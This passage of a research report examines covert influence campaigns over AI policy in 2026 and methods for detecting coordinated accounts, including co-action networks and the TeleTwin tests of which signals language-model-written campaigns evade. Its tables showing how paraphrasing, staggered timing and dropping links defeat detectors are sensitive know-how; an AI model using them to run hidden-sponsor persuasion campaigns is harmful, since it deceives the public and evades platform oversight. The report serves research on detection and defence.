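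In its reply, Leading the Future confirmed more of the connection than Johnston had been able to show. It said that it had not known about Acutus and did not use it, but that "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge", and that it had since dropped the vendor. So a contractor for the super PAC seems to have used the site, but nobody has shown that the super PAC asked for this or knew about it. Entergy and the coal coalition made similar defences, and records later undermined Entergy's. No comparable records about Leading the Future have become public.

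Other groups soon made the claim stronger. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, stated in its press release *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) that Leading the Future "was behind" the site. PauseAI wrote that the ownership trail appeared to lead back to OpenAI. Johnston had written more cautiously in the text that the super PAC "may be using Acutus", but the headline said that it appeared to be funding the site.

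Johnston is not a neutral investigator either. He wrote that an anonymous account had already attacked him with AI-generated tweets as part of the same political effort. One reader complained under the article that the Midas Project should disclose who writes and funds its publication, *Model Republic*. The complaint is fair but does little to weaken the main finding, because anyone could check it in the site's code.

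Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* reports that the site had almost no traffic and published nothing new after it was exposed. The site may have been intended for AI systems as well as people. Its operators had added files to invite AI companies' web crawlers to collect the articles, which might have let the site influence what chatbots tell their users.

### Accounts posing as activists

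Johnston and the journalist Taylor Lorenz later investigated two anonymous X accounts and connected them to Build American AI. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked people who warn about AI, using an insulting name for those who expect it to cause a catastrophe. The other, "John Doomer", posed as one of those people and claimed that an AI apocalypse was less than 12 months away. It also answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". That post appeared two weeks before an attack on the property of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. People associated with the super PAC had blamed such attacks on inflammatory language from AI's critics.

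Sponsors of astroturf campaigns normally invent supporters for their own cause. If the investigators are right about "John Doomer", the sponsor instead invented a repellent opponent to discredit its real opponents.

Neither report gives enough evidence to show that Leading the Future was behind the accounts. Obsolete repeats the finding without the evidence behind it. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* asserts that the super PAC funded the accounts, but its details are about who shared their posts, including the super PAC's co-leader Josh Vlasto and the OpenAI executive Jason Kwon. Sharing a post doesn't show that someone wrote it or paid for it. "Calls for violence" also overstates some of the material. "John Doomer" boasted of posting dryer lint to technology companies to clog their data centres' cooling systems,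 which reads more like parody. Neither report includes a reply from Leading the Future.

Johnston also documented pornographic bot accounts boosting posts connected with groups the super PAC supports. Anyone can buy such boosts for someone else's posts, so they are weak evidence of who paid.

### Paying people who already have an audience

In spring 2026 the marketing agency SM4 invited Lorenz, who reports on influencers and politics, to join a paid campaign for Build American AI. Lorenz wrote about the offer in *WIRED* instead. According to excerpts that the Tech Oversight Project reprinted, agencies were offering deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat. The sample script, written as if the speaker had just found this out and was telling friends, began "I just learned that China is trying really hard to beat the US" and went on to express worry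 about "me and my kids".

Two parenting influencers, Megan Linke and Uche Madson, posted videos in favour of American AI. Both labelled the videos as advertisements, but neither named the advertiser or responded to *WIRED*. OpenAI repeated that it had no corporate affiliation with Build American AI and had "not provided funding or any other support". Madson had 412,000 followers on Instagram, so at $5,000 a post an advertiser would pay about 1.2 cents per follower. Most of those followers chose to listen to her, whereas Acutus published 94 articles that almost nobody read.

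A larger set of campaigns ran through Urban Legend, a marketing firm that works mainly with right-wing influencers. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found that more than 80 influencers on X had posted links for at least two dozen AI-related campaigns. The investigator, Philip Dowdell, traced the links and found that they sent readers almost instantly through an intermediate address, mycreator.studio, which recorded the influencer and the campaign before sending them to the article. Many of the final web addresses contained the tag "urban_legend". An older domain that *WIRED* had already identified as the firm's used the same route. Archived code from 2023 included terms under which the firm pays influencers for each click, sign-up or donation.

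This is good evidence that the influencers stood to earn money from the posts. One who had shared more than a hundred of the links openly advertised for others to join. Almost none of the posts disclosed the payment. The tracking codes don't identify the clients, but one post was labeled an ad and named Build American AI. Some campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group linked to David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI. Others defended sales of Nvidia's chips to China, which suited Nvidia but doesn't prove that Nvidia paid. Urban Legend declined to comment.

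Urban Legend's campaigns promoted conflicting positions, so the firm evidently sells to whoever pays. A common theme was that Anthropic and OpenAI are too "woke", although the network was supposedly run on OpenAI's behalf. Build American AI wanted Americans to fear China's progress in AI, while other Urban Legend campaigns supported letting China buy better chips. Three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI.

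The least certain of these cases also concerns chips. In January 2026, more than a dozen conservative influencers attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to stop advanced AI chips from reaching China. *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) names Laura Loomer, Brad Parscale and Ryan Fournier among them. Techdirt's *Right Wing Influencers Caught Copy Pasting Identical Rants Against New AI Regulations* describes posts with the same wording and typing errors.

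People rarely make the same typing errors independently, so the posts almost certainly drew on a common text, which could have come from a paid brief or a friend's message in a group chat. Several of the accounts appeared to have ties to earlier campaigns by Influenceable, a firm that pays conservatives to post. But *Model Republic* wrote that "we don't know that Influenceable orchestrated this particular campaign", and acknowledged that there may have been no organiser at all. Techdirt quotes this caveat but still treats the posts as the work of lobbying firms, and calls such campaigns "generally quite effective" without giving evidence.

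### A coalition that left out its funder

OpenAI itself put money into a California campaign. In 2025 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, promoted competing ballot initiatives on AI and children, then compromised on the Parents and Kids Safe AI Act. The act would require AI companies to verify ages and add safeguards for users under 18. A new group, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, asked child safety organisations to support it.

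The coalition's messages and website did not mention OpenAI. The San Francisco Standard reported that OpenAI had entirely funded the coalition, and that some of its supporters learned this only later. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* quotes one nonprofit leader who had "a very grimy feeling" about it and called the emails "pretty misleading". OpenAI did not respond to Gizmodo.

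OpenAI had publicly backed the bill with Common Sense Media, and the *Wall Street Journal* had reported a $10 million pledge in January. Someone who followed AI policy closely could have guessed who funded the coalition, but the funder's identity was still relevant to the organisations deciding whether to lend it their names. The coalition was therefore a familiar kind of front group, with real members who probably did want children to be safer. It does not fit neatly among campaigns against regulation, because the bill would have placed new duties on OpenAI.

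### Chinese accounts against data centres

The best-documented covert campaigns against the American AI industry came from China. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned. The operators of both groups wrote their prompts in simplified Chinese and used VPNs to get around OpenAI's block on users in China.

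OpenAI named the first operation "Data Center Bandwagon". It was probably run by the social media team of a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. The team asked ChatGPT for short comments and comic strips about capacity auctions, in which a grid operator buys generating capacity in advance. The message was that data centres push up the price and ordinary households pay. Fake accounts on X posted the results next to links to genuine news stories about the auction price, which had hit its cap.

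OpenAI could read what its users typed and uploaded, including the team's work reports. The reports covered how to build believable everyday personas on Facebook, keep backup accounts, and hide the coordination between accounts. The team also asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. This was a step towards automation, but people still decided what to ask for and what to post.

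The second operation, "Tech and Tariffs", criticised US tariffs and technology policy. The operators wanted cartoons that showed President Trump but never Xi Jinping. One of them called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for hired commenters who flood a platform. The operators' vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they worked for.

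OpenAI believes it was also a target. From late 2025, a set of X accounts falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. None of them seemed to use text from OpenAI's models, so the company linked them to "Tech and Tariffs" through their behaviour. The accounts reposted some of the operation's material, and once, accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. This makes a connection likely, but OpenAI was assessing a campaign against itself.

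Neither operation found much of an audience. OpenAI found no evidence that "Data Center Bandwagon" had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity. It put "Tech and Tariffs" in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts, and found little or no engagement with most of that campaign's posts. This part of OpenAI's account deserves some trust because it plays down a threat that would have helped the company's case. OpenAI has a commercial interest in data centres and would have gained from portraying their opponents as dupes of China, but its lead investigator, Ben Nimmo, told reporters that "the debate existed already," according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate*.

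The research firm Graphika found similar activity by 119 fake accounts on ten platforms and linked them to Spamouflage, an operation affiliated with the Chinese state, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *China-Linked Bot Farm Spread Anti-Data Center Content, X And OpenAI Find* (2026).

### The 200 accounts on X

In late August X announced that it had found a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, of which 200, or one in a thousand, had posted about AI and energy "in a manner that could manipulate a legitimate debate". Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) covered the announcement, but the article did not support its headline, since it also described the opposition to data centres as "very real".

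X had not named the accounts, but its screenshots showed an obscure hashtag, "capacityauction". Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who had studied the fake conservative accounts of 2024, searched for it in a Clemson archive that keeps data from suspended accounts. He found 90 posts, all from January. At least 59 of the accounts had received no engagement. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," he said (Stan, 2026, *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*). X's announcement of its discovery had 3.2 million views.

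A search for one hashtag probably missed some of the 200 accounts, and a few of those might have done better. X's announcement and OpenAI's probably describe much the same operation, since OpenAI had listed the same hashtag in June and TechSpot noticed that at least two of X's sample images had appeared in OpenAI's report. Counting them as separate discoveries would exaggerate the Chinese effort.

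In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta asks what the other 199,800 accounts were doing and whether the 200 were a dedicated campaign or a sideline in a large spam business. X has not said. DiResta helped run the Stanford Internet Observatory, which used to analyse data that platforms released about such networks, so she has her own reasons to want platforms to resume releasing it. But she gives a useful example from 2022, when Twitter released data on six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the midterm elections. The networks had posted 705,864 tweets, 84 per cent of which got no likes.

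### How much of this was AI's work

The table rates the campaigns on the usual four questions. X's 200 accounts are in the same row as "Data Center Bandwagon" because they were probably part of it.

| Campaign | Was the sponsor hidden? | Were identities false? | Did a machine write the text? | Did AI agents carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Wire by Acutus | Yes | Yes, an invented reporter | Yes, most of it | Partly; an agent apparently ran interviews, but people set topics and published |
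| "John Doomer" and "Doomers are dumb" | Yes, if the link to Build American AI holds | Yes, at least for "John Doomer" | Unknown | No evidence |
| Build American AI's influencers | Yes; labelled as ads, with no advertiser named | No | No evidence | No evidence |
| Urban Legend's AI campaigns | Yes, in nearly every post | No | Unknown | No evidence |
| Posts against the AI OVERWATCH Act | Unknown; there may not have been one | No | Unknown | No evidence |
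| Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition | Yes, from the groups it recruited | No | No evidence | No evidence |
| "Data Center Bandwagon" and X's 200 accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not shown; operators asked for code to automate some tasks |
| "Tech and Tariffs" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No evidence |

Acutus is the only case in which an agent seems to have interacted with the campaign's targets, and a person still had to create each topic and press the button to publish. The two Chinese operations were AI-assisted, with people asking a chatbot for batches of text and images.

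Most of the campaigns that promoted the industry's views used older methods. Their organisers mainly paid for access to people and groups that others already trusted, such as parenting influencers, conservative commentators and child safety groups, although they could easily have afforded any amount of machine-written text. This fits the cost estimates for AI campaigns, in which writing is nearly free and a credible sender is expensive. Searching for AI-written text would therefore have missed these campaigns.

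The list also depends on how the cases were found. The Midas Project investigated four of the six campaigns said to favour the industry, and AI companies or platforms supplied most of the evidence on the Chinese campaigns. Nobody with comparable resources seems to have spent the year examining the website code of groups that favour regulation, so the table can't show which side runs more astroturf campaigns.

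### Calling real opponents fake

Some supporters of the industry go further and say that American groups opposed to AI are fronts for China. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, an NPR report from June 2026, traces the claim among wealthy investors and politicians. Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, said of local opposition to data centres that "some of this is foreign-sourced dark money". Gavin Baker, a fund manager, suggested on the technology podcast *All-In* that China's Communist Party might be paying for a campaign.

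The most specific accusation came from Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and investor in Stratos, an enormous data centre planned for Utah. After a local council approved the project in May and opposition grew, O'Leary said an analysis of IP addresses had uncovered "two cells" working for the Chinese government. He named the nonprofit Alliance for a Better Utah and the consultancy Elevate Strategies, and claimed there was evidence of millions of dollars from China. An IP address can suggest where someone connected to the internet, but it doesn't show who funds a nonprofit.

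Both organisations denied the claim. NPR checked the Alliance's tax documents, which showed revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade, and no sign of payments in the millions. Elevate said nobody paid it for its posts about the data centre. O'Leary did not respond to NPR's requests for comment. On present evidence, the answer to all four grading questions is no for both groups. They campaigned under their own names, and the Alliance went to court on behalf of five named county residents.

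In May, the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a nonprofit that mostly advocates for the cryptocurrency industry, published a broader version of the theory. Its report claimed that Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and American leftists with Chinese backing were working together against data centres. NPR found little direct evidence in the report, and several of the groups it named denied receiving Chinese funding. The House Energy and Commerce Committee nevertheless asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing on foreign propaganda. According to Axios, the committee's letter cited an estimate that opposition had delayed or obstructed $45.8 billion of data centre projects in Virginia alone, though that estimate doesn't show who funds the opposition.

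Accusations that China was influencing some of the opposition began before OpenAI published anything about Chinese accounts. Reports by OpenAI and later X then gave the accusers a real example. Tommy Tuberville, a senator running for governor of Alabama, had repeatedly made the accusation, and Alabama Daily News reported his remarks alongside X's announcement. But the Chinese accounts were copying an argument that Americans were already making, and hardly anyone saw their posts. DiResta compares the accusations to the mistake some on the left made after 2016, when they blamed "Russian bots" for views that many Americans sincerely held.

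Estimates of how widespread the opposition is vary, partly because pollsters ask different questions. A Harvard and MIT poll found 32 per cent of Americans against data centres in their area and 40 per cent in favour, while Gallup found 71 per cent against. A University of Pennsylvania survey in August found 61 per cent against, up 12 points since early spring. Even the lowest figure represents tens of millions of people, and ninety posts from January can't explain opposition on that scale.

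Linvill told NPR that he could not rule out secret Chinese payments to influencers or others, but he saw no need for them because the people talking about data centres were "real people with real passions". In Utah, O'Leary agreed to cut Stratos to a quarter of its original size after the state senate president raised concerns.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, faced similar suspicion. He warned that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone, and when his message spread widely, some people called it a planted campaign. Obsolete replied that no astroturf campaign could get more than 100 million views on X in a day, but a large audience doesn't make a message independent. A better argument is that Coxon is a real person who spoke under his own name, and that nobody has identified a sponsor.

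The Utah nonprofit could answer its accuser with ten years of tax documents. Residents who organise through a group chat have no financial records to publish, so they would find it much harder to prove that nobody is paying them.

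## Detecting coordinated accounts on social media

Accounts on X or Telegram leave a public record of what they posted and when, which gives investigators more evidence than a neighbourhood group chat does. Someone who runs a hundred fake accounts has to make them push the same message, so comparing their records often reveals that they acted together. It doesn't reveal who paid for the campaign, and it may not reveal whether the accounts belong to real people.

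### From single accounts to groups

Early research assessed accounts one at a time, using features such as posting rate to estimate whether software was running each one. This works for crude spam, but it misses accounts run by paid staff. Schoch and colleagues point out that automated accounts make up only a small part of astroturfing campaigns, and that the accuracy of bot detectors is in doubt.

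Language models make it even harder to detect coordination from a single account, because a model can give each persona its own voice and plausible interests, such as baseball. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) warns that every account may behave within normal limits while the group carries out a plan.

Comparing accounts as a group can reveal coordination even when each profile looks convincing. One person sharing an obscure article on electricity prices is not suspicious. But if forty accounts share that article in the same minute, and do something similar on ten other days, they are probably working together.

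Meta's policy on coordinated inauthentic behaviour also applies to groups. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) quote Meta's definition in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*. It requires coordination, deception and fake accounts that are "central to the operation". The definition doesn't mention whether the posts are true, so a network can break the rule with accurate posts. Meta normally removes the whole network, including members whose posts would be acceptable from a real person.

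This definition requires fake accounts, which leaves a large gap. The parenting influencers who promoted American AI and the commentators who posted Urban Legend's links used their own accounts, so the definition excludes them no matter how well the sponsor hid. Advertising rules may still apply to them.

Outsiders can't easily check how well platforms apply such rules. Starting in October 2018, Twitter released the posts of accounts it had removed for taking part in hidden campaigns, and much detection research depends on those files. X, by contrast, did not name the accounts in the Chinese bot farm it announced in August 2026. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Are we being manipulated?* (2026) lists Meta and Reddit among the platforms where researchers have much less access to data. In 2026, Di Marco and colleagues were still using tweets from the 2019 UK election and Twitter's old releases.

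### How the standard method works

Most researchers look for coordination by building a co-action network, a graph that links accounts which repeatedly do the same thing. The details vary, but the usual steps are:

1. List each account's actions, such as the links it shared or the posts it reposted.
2. Give more weight to actions that few accounts took.
3. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is.
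4. Keep only the strongest links between accounts.
5. Divide the linked accounts into clusters.
6. Read what the accounts in each cluster posted, and decide what the cluster is.

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine. Each account becomes a list with one entry for every link that anyone shared, 1 if the account shared it and 0 if it did not. The cosine is the number of links two accounts have in common, divided by the square root of the product of their link totals. If accounts A and B each shared four links and had three in common, their similarity is 3/√(4 × 4), or 0.75. Scores range from 0 for accounts with no links in common to 1 for accounts that shared exactly the same links.

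How suspicious a score of 0.75 is depends on what the three links were. A common weight for a link is ln(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of accounts in the data and *n* is the number that shared the link. In a set of 1,000 accounts, a front-page story that 500 shared gets a weight of 0.69, and a blog post that ten shared gets 4.61.

If A and B's three common links were all front-page stories and each account's fourth link was a different obscure post, their weighted similarity would be 0.06, and they would look like two ordinary newspaper readers. If the three common links were obscure posts and each account's fourth was a different front-page story, the weighted similarity would be 0.99, and the accounts would look coordinated. The unweighted score is 0.75 in both cases.

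Even with good weights, some unrelated accounts will look alike because there are so many pairs to compare. Ten thousand accounts form almost 50 million pairs, so if one pair in a million matched closely by coincidence, there would be about 50 false links. Researchers therefore set a minimum threshold for linking two accounts. For reposts, Schoch and colleagues linked two accounts only if they had reposted the same thing within a minute of each other at least ten times.

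Another option is to keep a fixed share of the links between accounts. Di Marco and colleagues use UK election data in which 1.2 million people posted 11.3 million tweets. They start with the most influential users and count a user as coordinated if their similarity score with another of these users is in the top 1 per cent. A cut-off like this always labels some accounts as coordinated, even in a debate that nobody is manipulating.

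The last step matters partly because a cluster may turn out to be a newspaper's regional feeds, a fan club, a political party's volunteers or forty fake accounts posing as voters, and no formula can distinguish them. Di Marco and colleagues describe their findings in the UK data as "coordinated behaviour", without the word "inauthentic", because the data don't show whether the accounts were genuine.

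### Traces of centrally run campaigns

The method has performed well on real campaigns from before language models. The clearest evidence comes from South Korea, where the secret service ran an online campaign to influence national elections in 2012. Investigators recovered the account names from agents' laptops, and the names later appeared in court documents. Researchers seldom get a list like this, compiled without detection software. Keller and colleagues used it in 2020 to compare the agents with ordinary Twitter users, and found that traces of central coordination distinguished the two groups.

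Schoch, Keller and colleagues then tried the same approach on every campaign that Twitter had disclosed up to February 2021. Including the Korean case, there were 46 campaigns, and the main analysis covered the 33 with at least 50,000 tweets. They linked accounts that posted the same message within a minute of each other ("co-tweeting"), or that repeatedly retweeted the same message within a minute of each other ("co-retweeting"). An account counted as detected if it was linked to any other. On average, this rule found 74 per cent of the accounts in a campaign.

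They attribute the result to the hired staff's incentives. The organiser wants a crowd of distinctive, believable citizens, but the staff want to finish their shift. Checking how much effort each employee puts into a persona is expensive, so many copy and paste, or post from several accounts at once. Staff also tend to post during office hours and much less on days off, whereas ordinary users are more active in the evening. In campaigns connected with Iran and the United Arab Emirates, activity fell on Fridays.

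A campaign's accounts can be connected even when they pose as opponents. The Internet Research Agency ran some accounts as Black Lives Matter activists and others as Trump supporters, but its English-language accounts formed one large network. Some of the supposed activists used the hashtag #OscarsSoWhite, as did some accounts posing as black gun owners.

Schoch and colleagues built comparison groups for campaigns aimed at six countries to measure how often the rule would wrongly flag ordinary users. They first sampled users in the right country and matched them to the fake accounts by how much they tweeted. For a harder test, they then sampled users who had also joined the same debates with the same hashtags. In the American case, the rule flagged more than 80 per cent of the fake accounts and about 1 per cent of the ordinary users.

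Those rates were measured with a comparison group the same size as the campaign, but in a real debate, genuine users usually far outnumber fake ones. If 500 of the 100,000 accounts in a debate were fake, a method with the same rates would catch 400 of them but also flag 995 real people, so more than two-thirds of the flagged accounts would be genuine. The share of genuine users flagged could also be higher in a larger group, because each person has more chances to match somebody by accident.

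The 74 per cent may also be too high. If Twitter found the campaigns by looking for accounts that posted the same things together, a researcher using the same method will find them again. Schoch and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that Twitter released the Iranian accounts in batches months apart even though accounts in different batches had been co-tweeting, which suggests that Twitter was not relying on the same method at the time. The Korean list answers the objection better because Twitter had no part in it.

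The people who posted for these campaigns took shortcuts that an operator with a language model has less need to take. The model can word each of a hundred posts differently, and a scheduling program can publish them outside working hours, such as on Sunday night.

### Signals that survive language models

The most detailed test of what remains is *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, October 2026). The researchers collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts in Gaza and Iran between March and August 2025. They then added a campaign of fake channels to this real data, without posting anything on Telegram, so they knew exactly which channels belonged to the campaign.

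The researchers created 20 kinds of campaign by varying the wording, timing and links, and generated each kind three times. A language model wrote all the posts. Each campaign had five, ten or twenty channels. Each channel imitated the style of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, along with one or four posts that pushed an invented story, such as one about a fictitious relief group diverting aid convoys.

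The researchers scored each channel by how many matching posts it shared with other channels, and adjusted the score for how much the channel published. Without that adjustment, large news channels ranked above the campaign's channels, because outlets covering the same war inevitably publish similar posts.

Each score in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen campaign channel looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

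| What the detector compares | Campaign that suits the detector | Score | Campaign that evades it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Every channel posts the same text | 1.00 | Each channel paraphrases | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posting times | All post within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Shared links | Posts carry the same link | 1.00 | Posts carry no link | About 0.5 |
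| Similar words | Paraphrases that repeat an unusual name | 0.86–0.93 | Vague claims with no unusual name | 0.74–0.80 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One vague campaign post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

Identical text exposed the Bonner letters and many of the net neutrality comments, but it is the easiest signal for a language model to remove. Counting similar words helps, but much less when a campaign is small, with a score of 0.63 for five channels. Comparing meaning works far better. Software turns each post into a list of numbers that represents what the post is about, then looks for posts with similar numbers. This method found campaigns that mixed Russian and English as easily as those in one language, so translation alone does little to hide a campaign.

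Grimme, Pohl and colleagues had already found in *Lost in Transformation* that simple similarity measures miss AI-written campaigns, although large campaigns whose messages all appear at the same time remain detectable. Operators also make mistakes, and *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examines an AI-driven campaign through the prompt instructions and repeated passages left in its text. The Clemson network's replies contained similar errors.

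**Timing.** A scheduling program can easily stagger posts over a few hours, and software doesn't keep office hours that would give it away. Fast reactions were never conclusive evidence of coordination either. In the real Telegram data, one in ten forwarded messages went out within roughly two minutes of the original because news channels were following a war.

**Shared links.** Many campaigns want people to do something, such as sign a petition or use a web form to write to an official, and they need a link for that. Paying influencers by results, as Urban Legend did, also depends on traceable links. Shared links should therefore remain useful for detecting these campaigns. Antonakaki and Ioannidis say that operators lose nothing by dropping links, which is true if the aim is only to make an opinion look popular. Shared links should be less useful against campaigns of that kind.

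**Account creation.** A language model can write a different biography for every account, but it can't change an account's registration date. Schoch and colleagues found groups of accounts in every campaign that became active or fell silent at about the same time, possibly because staff had been ordered to post more or open new accounts. An operator can buy older accounts to avoid this, but will keep needing replacements as platforms remove fake accounts. Neither Schoch and colleagues nor Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured how well creation dates work on their own. The fake Telegram channels all had only two weeks of history, which the detectors did not use.

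**Technical infrastructure.** Better writing doesn't hide the internet connections, devices and phone numbers behind a set of accounts. An operator can disguise an IP address with a VPN, as the Chinese ChatGPT users did, but this is an old problem that language models barely affect. Only the platform can see most of this information, though outsiders can sometimes find public substitutes, such as the intermediate web address that linked Urban Legend's influencers.

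Outsiders can also easily misread technical evidence. After strikes on data centres owned by the Russian company Yandex, viral posts claimed that the damage had silenced Russian bots, with examples involving Germany's AfD, Trump's MAGA movement and Reform UK. Graphika tested the claims in *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* and found no notable decline in activity. The supposed evidence for the bots was therefore wrong, although the movements could still have had bots that ran from somewhere else.

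Some researchers ignore the text of posts. Ezzeddine, Ayoub and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing influence campaigns in the age of LLMs*, trained a classifier to recognise state-sponsored trolls from the order in which accounts posted and shared, and from how other users responded. Rewording a post changes neither. The Clemson accounts, for example, constantly replied to strangers but never to anyone who answered them. Better prose would not have hidden that pattern, but an agent that could hold a conversation might have.

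### Quiet campaigns

Quiet campaigns are harder to catch than the last row of the table suggests. A score of 0.87 means that the fake channels usually rank above a typical real channel. But an investigator with limited time reads the most suspicious channels first, and those were mostly real. When ten fake channels each posted one vague claim a day in their own voice, the ten highest-ranked channels included an average of 0.3 fake channels. When the fake channels only paraphrased, the average was one.

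The investigator could lower the threshold, but would then flag many more real channels. When the threshold was low enough to catch eight of the ten fake channels in the harder case, the detector also flagged 16.6 per cent of the real ones. If all 195 real channels were active, that is about 32, so four out of five flagged channels would be real. In the louder campaigns, the detector caught the same share of fake channels while wrongly flagging fewer than one real channel on average.

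The mistakes also fell unevenly. Antonakaki and Ioannidis sorted the real channels by political perspective and found these error rates for the quiet campaign:

| Type of real channel | Share wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Alternative geopolitics | 30% |
| Open-source intelligence aggregators | 29% |
| Aligned with Iran | 27% |
| Pro-Russian | 16% |
| Palestinian or Arab | 2% |
| Israeli | 0% |

The detector that compared words affected a different group, flagging five of the eight Israeli channels in the data (62.5 per cent) during the war between Iran and Israel. The researchers attribute such results to group members repeating the same sources. An aggregator that relays the same news agencies as its rivals looks coordinated because its output is similar to theirs. A platform that removed accounts on this evidence would unintentionally affect some political communities much more than others.

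Posting rarely probably also makes a campaign less persuasive. A study by He and colleagues simulated debates among 200 AI agents that stood in for people, and added 80 more that all argued for one side. When the 80 posted in every round, they shifted the group's opinion. When they posted in every eighth round, opinion ended up close to where it would have been without them. The "people" were language models, so this is weak evidence about real audiences. Still, a campaign that posts rarely enough to avoid detection may also go unnoticed by its audience, unless it has a great many accounts or a few very well-placed ones.

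### Simulated campaigns and real ones

All tests of detectors on AI-written campaigns involve some simulation, and it matters which part is simulated. In the Telegram results above, the campaign was artificial but the background was real. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also simulated both. They built a "digital twin" of the Telegram network, in which a language model imitated the habits of 100 channels, based on each channel's earlier posts. Real messages from 20 state-affiliated channels supplied the news.

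The twin was realistic in some respects. Its daily volume of posts about the conflict roughly tracked the real volume, and it posted more about the conflict when war broke out in June 2025 without being instructed to, although the increase was far too small. On the first day, its volume of these posts was 2.2 times the recent norm, compared with 10.6 times in reality.

No detector worked in the simulation. The detector that compared meaning had found every paraphrased campaign with four posts a day in the real data, but here it scored about 0.6. To catch 80 per cent of the fake channels, it had to flag more than half of the ordinary ones. The main reason was that the simulated channels all sounded alike. By the researchers' measure, a typical simulated channel was about 40 times as similar in meaning to its neighbours as a typical real channel was. The fake channels also published more cover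 posts than before, which diluted the signal.

This failure is better evidence about simulations than about Telegram. Researchers who test a detector only on simulated users may conclude that detection is hopeless when the problem is their simulated background. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also suggest that real platforms could become more like the twin as ordinary people use language models to write their posts. That is possible, but people use many models and give them different instructions, whereas a single model generated every channel in the twin.

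BotSim, an earlier project, simulated a network of bots run by language models on a platform resembling Twitter. According to Antonakaki and Ioannidis, detectors trained on older collections of bots were less accurate on BotSim's bots. BotSim tested detection of individual accounts, so its result supports the shift to analyzing groups but doesn't show how well group methods would work. In the Orlando simulation, by contrast, AI operators that weren't told to hide were easy to distinguish as a group.

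*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, November 2026) combines AI-text detection with a search for coordinated activity. Grimme had a GPT model write messages, placed them in streams of real posts, and compared several detectors that estimate whether a single message is AI-written. The best was based on RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model that researchers often adapt to sort texts. Grimme then added up its results by user, time window and topic, so that a burst of apparently AI-written posts on one subject would stand out as a "micro-campaign" even if the detector was wrong about some of them. This method recovered clear patterns from the artificial campaigns.

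Adding up the results makes sense when a detector's mistakes are random, because they should be scattered across users and topics. It helps less if the detector regularly mistakes one kind of human writing for a machine's, since people who write that way may also discuss the same topics. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* that such detectors often fail on real platforms, mainly because researchers lack examples of known origin.

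Grimme also applied the method to posts about the 2024 US presidential election and found growing amounts of AI-written content, along with coordinated activity across users, periods and new topics. Of these tests, this one comes closest to studying real AI-written campaigns. But there is no list of the real campaigns in that data, so nobody can tell how many of the patterns were campaigns and how many were enthusiastic supporters using a chatbot.

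The evidence therefore lacks a test on real AI-run campaigns whose members are known. Schoch and colleagues studied real campaigns with known members, but people wrote the posts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis used a language model and knew which accounts belonged to each campaign, but they invented the campaigns. *IO Factory* (2026), another simulation, argues that detecting content is not enough and leaves the comparison with real campaigns to later work. A platform could fill this gap by releasing the posts of an AI-run network it had removed, as Twitter used to do with older networks.

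### Genuine activists coordinate too

Activists agree on slogans, share each other's links and post at set times, so a method that looks for coordination could easily flag them. *Early Detection of Promoted Campaigns on Social Media* (2017) describes distinguishing campaigns from grassroots conversation as a problem in both theory and practice, and works with advertisements instead because they are easier to define.

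Schoch and colleagues reply that activists coordinate differently. Without central instructions, they pick up messages from friends, change them a little and pass them on over hours or days. To check this, the researchers examined #allesindenArm, a German campaign during the Covid-19 pandemic in which influencers and ordinary users encouraged people to get vaccinated. Although some participants coordinated openly, they co-tweeted and co-retweeted about as little as random users did, and they posted at the same times of day as other people.

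This result is useful, but it comes from one campaign, which was easy for the method because participants wrote personal messages about their own reasons. Many advocacy groups give supporters a button that posts a ready-made text. If several thousand people press it soon after an email goes out, many identical posts will appear within the same minute. Those supporters are as genuine as union members who send in a form letter, but they would look just like the hired staff the rule is meant to catch.

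Schoch and colleagues reduce false positives by leaving out ordinary retweets, which produced the most of them, especially in Venezuela. Real supporters retweet messages they like. It is much harder to find an innocent explanation when two accounts post the same original words in the same minute.

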